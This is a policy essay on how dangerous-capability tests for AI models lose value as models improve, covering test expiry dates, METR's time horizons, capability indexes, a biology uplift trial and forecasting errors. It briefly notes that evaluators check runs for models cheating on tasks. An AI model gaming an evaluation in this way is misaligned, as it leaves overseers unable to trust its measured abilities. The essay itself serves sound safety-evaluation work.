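An AI developer could give a test result an expiry date in the same way. A low score might justify ordinary safeguards for four months, after which the developer would have to test again or treat the model as if it had reached the threshold. This would help most with models whose weights are published, because people keep finding better ways to elicit what a model can do. The test itself could also expire for the developer's best models, while remaining in use for small models that still fail many of its items.

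Retesting takes work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff adjust the software around the model on a small set of tasks, run every task in the main set six times, and check suspicious runs for cheating.

NIST can schedule years ahead because the effort needed to attack a longer key is fairly predictable, but its process is slow. A guide by Encryption Consulting still lists a revision from March 2019 as the current final version of NIST's rules. The 2024 draft gives roughly six years' notice, which would be useless for an AI test that may last less than a year.

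### New, hidden and generated items

The obvious remedy for a test that has become too easy is to add harder items. METR did this in January 2026 to the tasks it uses to measure how long a piece of work AI agents can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, with the number that take people eight hours or more rising from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new tasks lowered the upper end of the range of plausible results from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

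The relief was short. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

Hidden and generated items help keep models from learning the answers. METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only with providers that retain no data, while the newest CAPTCHA families use scripts that produce endless new puzzles. Both methods make a pass more trustworthy as evidence of ability. But neither changes b, the difficulty in the formula, so an able model will pass the new items as easily as the old ones, and only harder items will restore the lost information.

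Harder items are expensive because someone has to establish how hard they are. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and records how long the successful attempts take. Three people each attempting ten 40-hour tasks would need 1,200 hours of skilled work, and some of those attempts will fail and provide no completion time. For some tasks METR has to use an expert's guess instead.

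AI has not yet taken over the work of designing evaluations. In November, METR asked models to design new ones, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

New items also make scores harder to compare with earlier ones. If a model scores 80% on last year's test and its successor scores 60% on this year's, nobody can tell which is more capable unless the tests share some items or some models took both. METR could compare its two sets of tasks because it ran the same models on each, and it found that the estimates had changed mainly because of the tasks and random noise. A threshold defined as a score on the old set would have needed recalculating.

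### Scales without a fixed top

METR's time horizon avoids a maximum score by measuring ability in hours of human work. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The curve uses essentially the same formula as item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A 50% horizon of two hours refers to the human expert's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

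A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only with tasks that the model sometimes fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Understanding AI reports that the model's plausible horizons ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models' horizon is now about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, METR will need tasks that take a month of human work within about eight months.

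The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, a model that appeared to reach it might have a true horizon of anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

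Tasks also don't get harder at a steady rate as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who extrapolated from progress in the 2-to-30-minute range would have expected later progress sooner than it came.

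Horizons can also be much shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons at 80% reliability with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and need less background knowledge. A week-long horizon therefore should not be read as the ability to replace an employee for a week. These gaps are less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can often choose a well-defined target and check automatically whether an attack worked.

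Epoch AI's capability index combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Suppose that models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and models B and C on a hard one. Because B was tested on both, a statistical model can place all three models and both benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, and Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof" in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

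Old benchmarks can saturate without ending the series, but the index still needs some that the best models fail. FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, used to be one. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on it, and at that score each item with a = 1 provides less than a quarter of the information it would at 50%. The index therefore still faces a shortage of hard tasks, though it can draw replacements from many research groups instead of one.

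A single number can also hide the ability that matters. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against placing people and AI models on one line and tries four separate skills instead. Its reason is that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, as CAPTCHAs are meant to be. A jump like Claude Mythos Preview's in exploiting software flaws might barely move a general index. For thresholds, the index is probably more useful as a trigger for retesting. A developer could declare that its dangerous-capability test results expire once the index has risen by a set amount.

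Anthropic's research threshold already depends partly on a scale of this kind. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) explains that METR estimated the acceleration from scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence. The scale's units may also be uneven. If later steps are easier than earlier ones, steady progress will look like acceleration.

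### Trials with people

Several thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help. A trial can measure this directly by giving the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks modeled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests to those models. The other 76 had only the internet.

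Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though chance could also explain that gap. With all the tasks pooled, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

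The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further through most tasks, even when they did not finish.

The result is still a useful check on proxy tests. Models were already outscoring experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet novices with access to them did little better than novices without. Some of the difficulty was in using the models, so a more practised group might have gained more. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

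Such results go out of date quickly. The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, after the companies had replaced most of the models tested. By December 2026, more than 15 months had passed since the trial, enough for about four doublings of METR's time horizon. That horizon measures software work, and laboratory skill may not improve at the same rate. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, and the figures are now too old to rule out help from a current model.

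A pilot study by METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some idea of how much can change in one generation of models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out four months apart, so a trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish would have missed the change. The pilot covers a single task in AI research, and the exact figure may not carry over to other tasks.

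The pilot's design suggests a cheaper way to keep trials current: testers can compare each new model with the previous one on the same task. The developer would then have to add up the gains across generations, because a threshold like OpenAI's is defined by how much a model helps compared with the tools of 2021.

### Forecasting when models will pass

Margins and expiry dates both depend on a forecast of how fast models will improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

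The table adds the median forecasts for 2025 from a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
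| FrontierMath | Survey: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Survey: 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | Survey: 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but still badly underestimated it. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of the year, and his forecasts got better.

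One-year forecasts did better than this, but the survey was furthest off on Cybench, the test in the table that comes closest to measuring a dangerous ability. Long-range forecasts did worst. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

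To calculate how such errors affect a margin, we can convert each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals a(θ − b) in the formula above and so rises linearly with ability. The FrontierMath score went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, a rise in log-odds of about 0.35 a month. Todd had also forecast 97% for 2030, and his two forecasts together imply a rise of only about 0.09 a month.

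Suppose a dangerous-capability test behaved the same way, and a developer needed six months to prepare safeguards before a model scored 80%. At the rate Todd's forecasts imply, the developer could wait until 70% to start, but at the actual rate it would have to start at 33%. If it had trusted the forecast and waited for 70%, it would have had about six weeks to prepare.

The same error affects expiry dates. A developer that relied on Todd's forecast for 2030 might have kept using the test until 2029, although models would have nearly exhausted it three years earlier. The date should therefore come from the fast end of the forecast instead of the middle, and the test should expire sooner if a model reaches a set score, such as 50%. Revising the date every few months can avoid most of the long-range error.

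If progress slows, these rules would retire tests that could have been used for years longer. The developer would then have spent a week or two on an unnecessary retest, or a few months if the retest required a trial with people.
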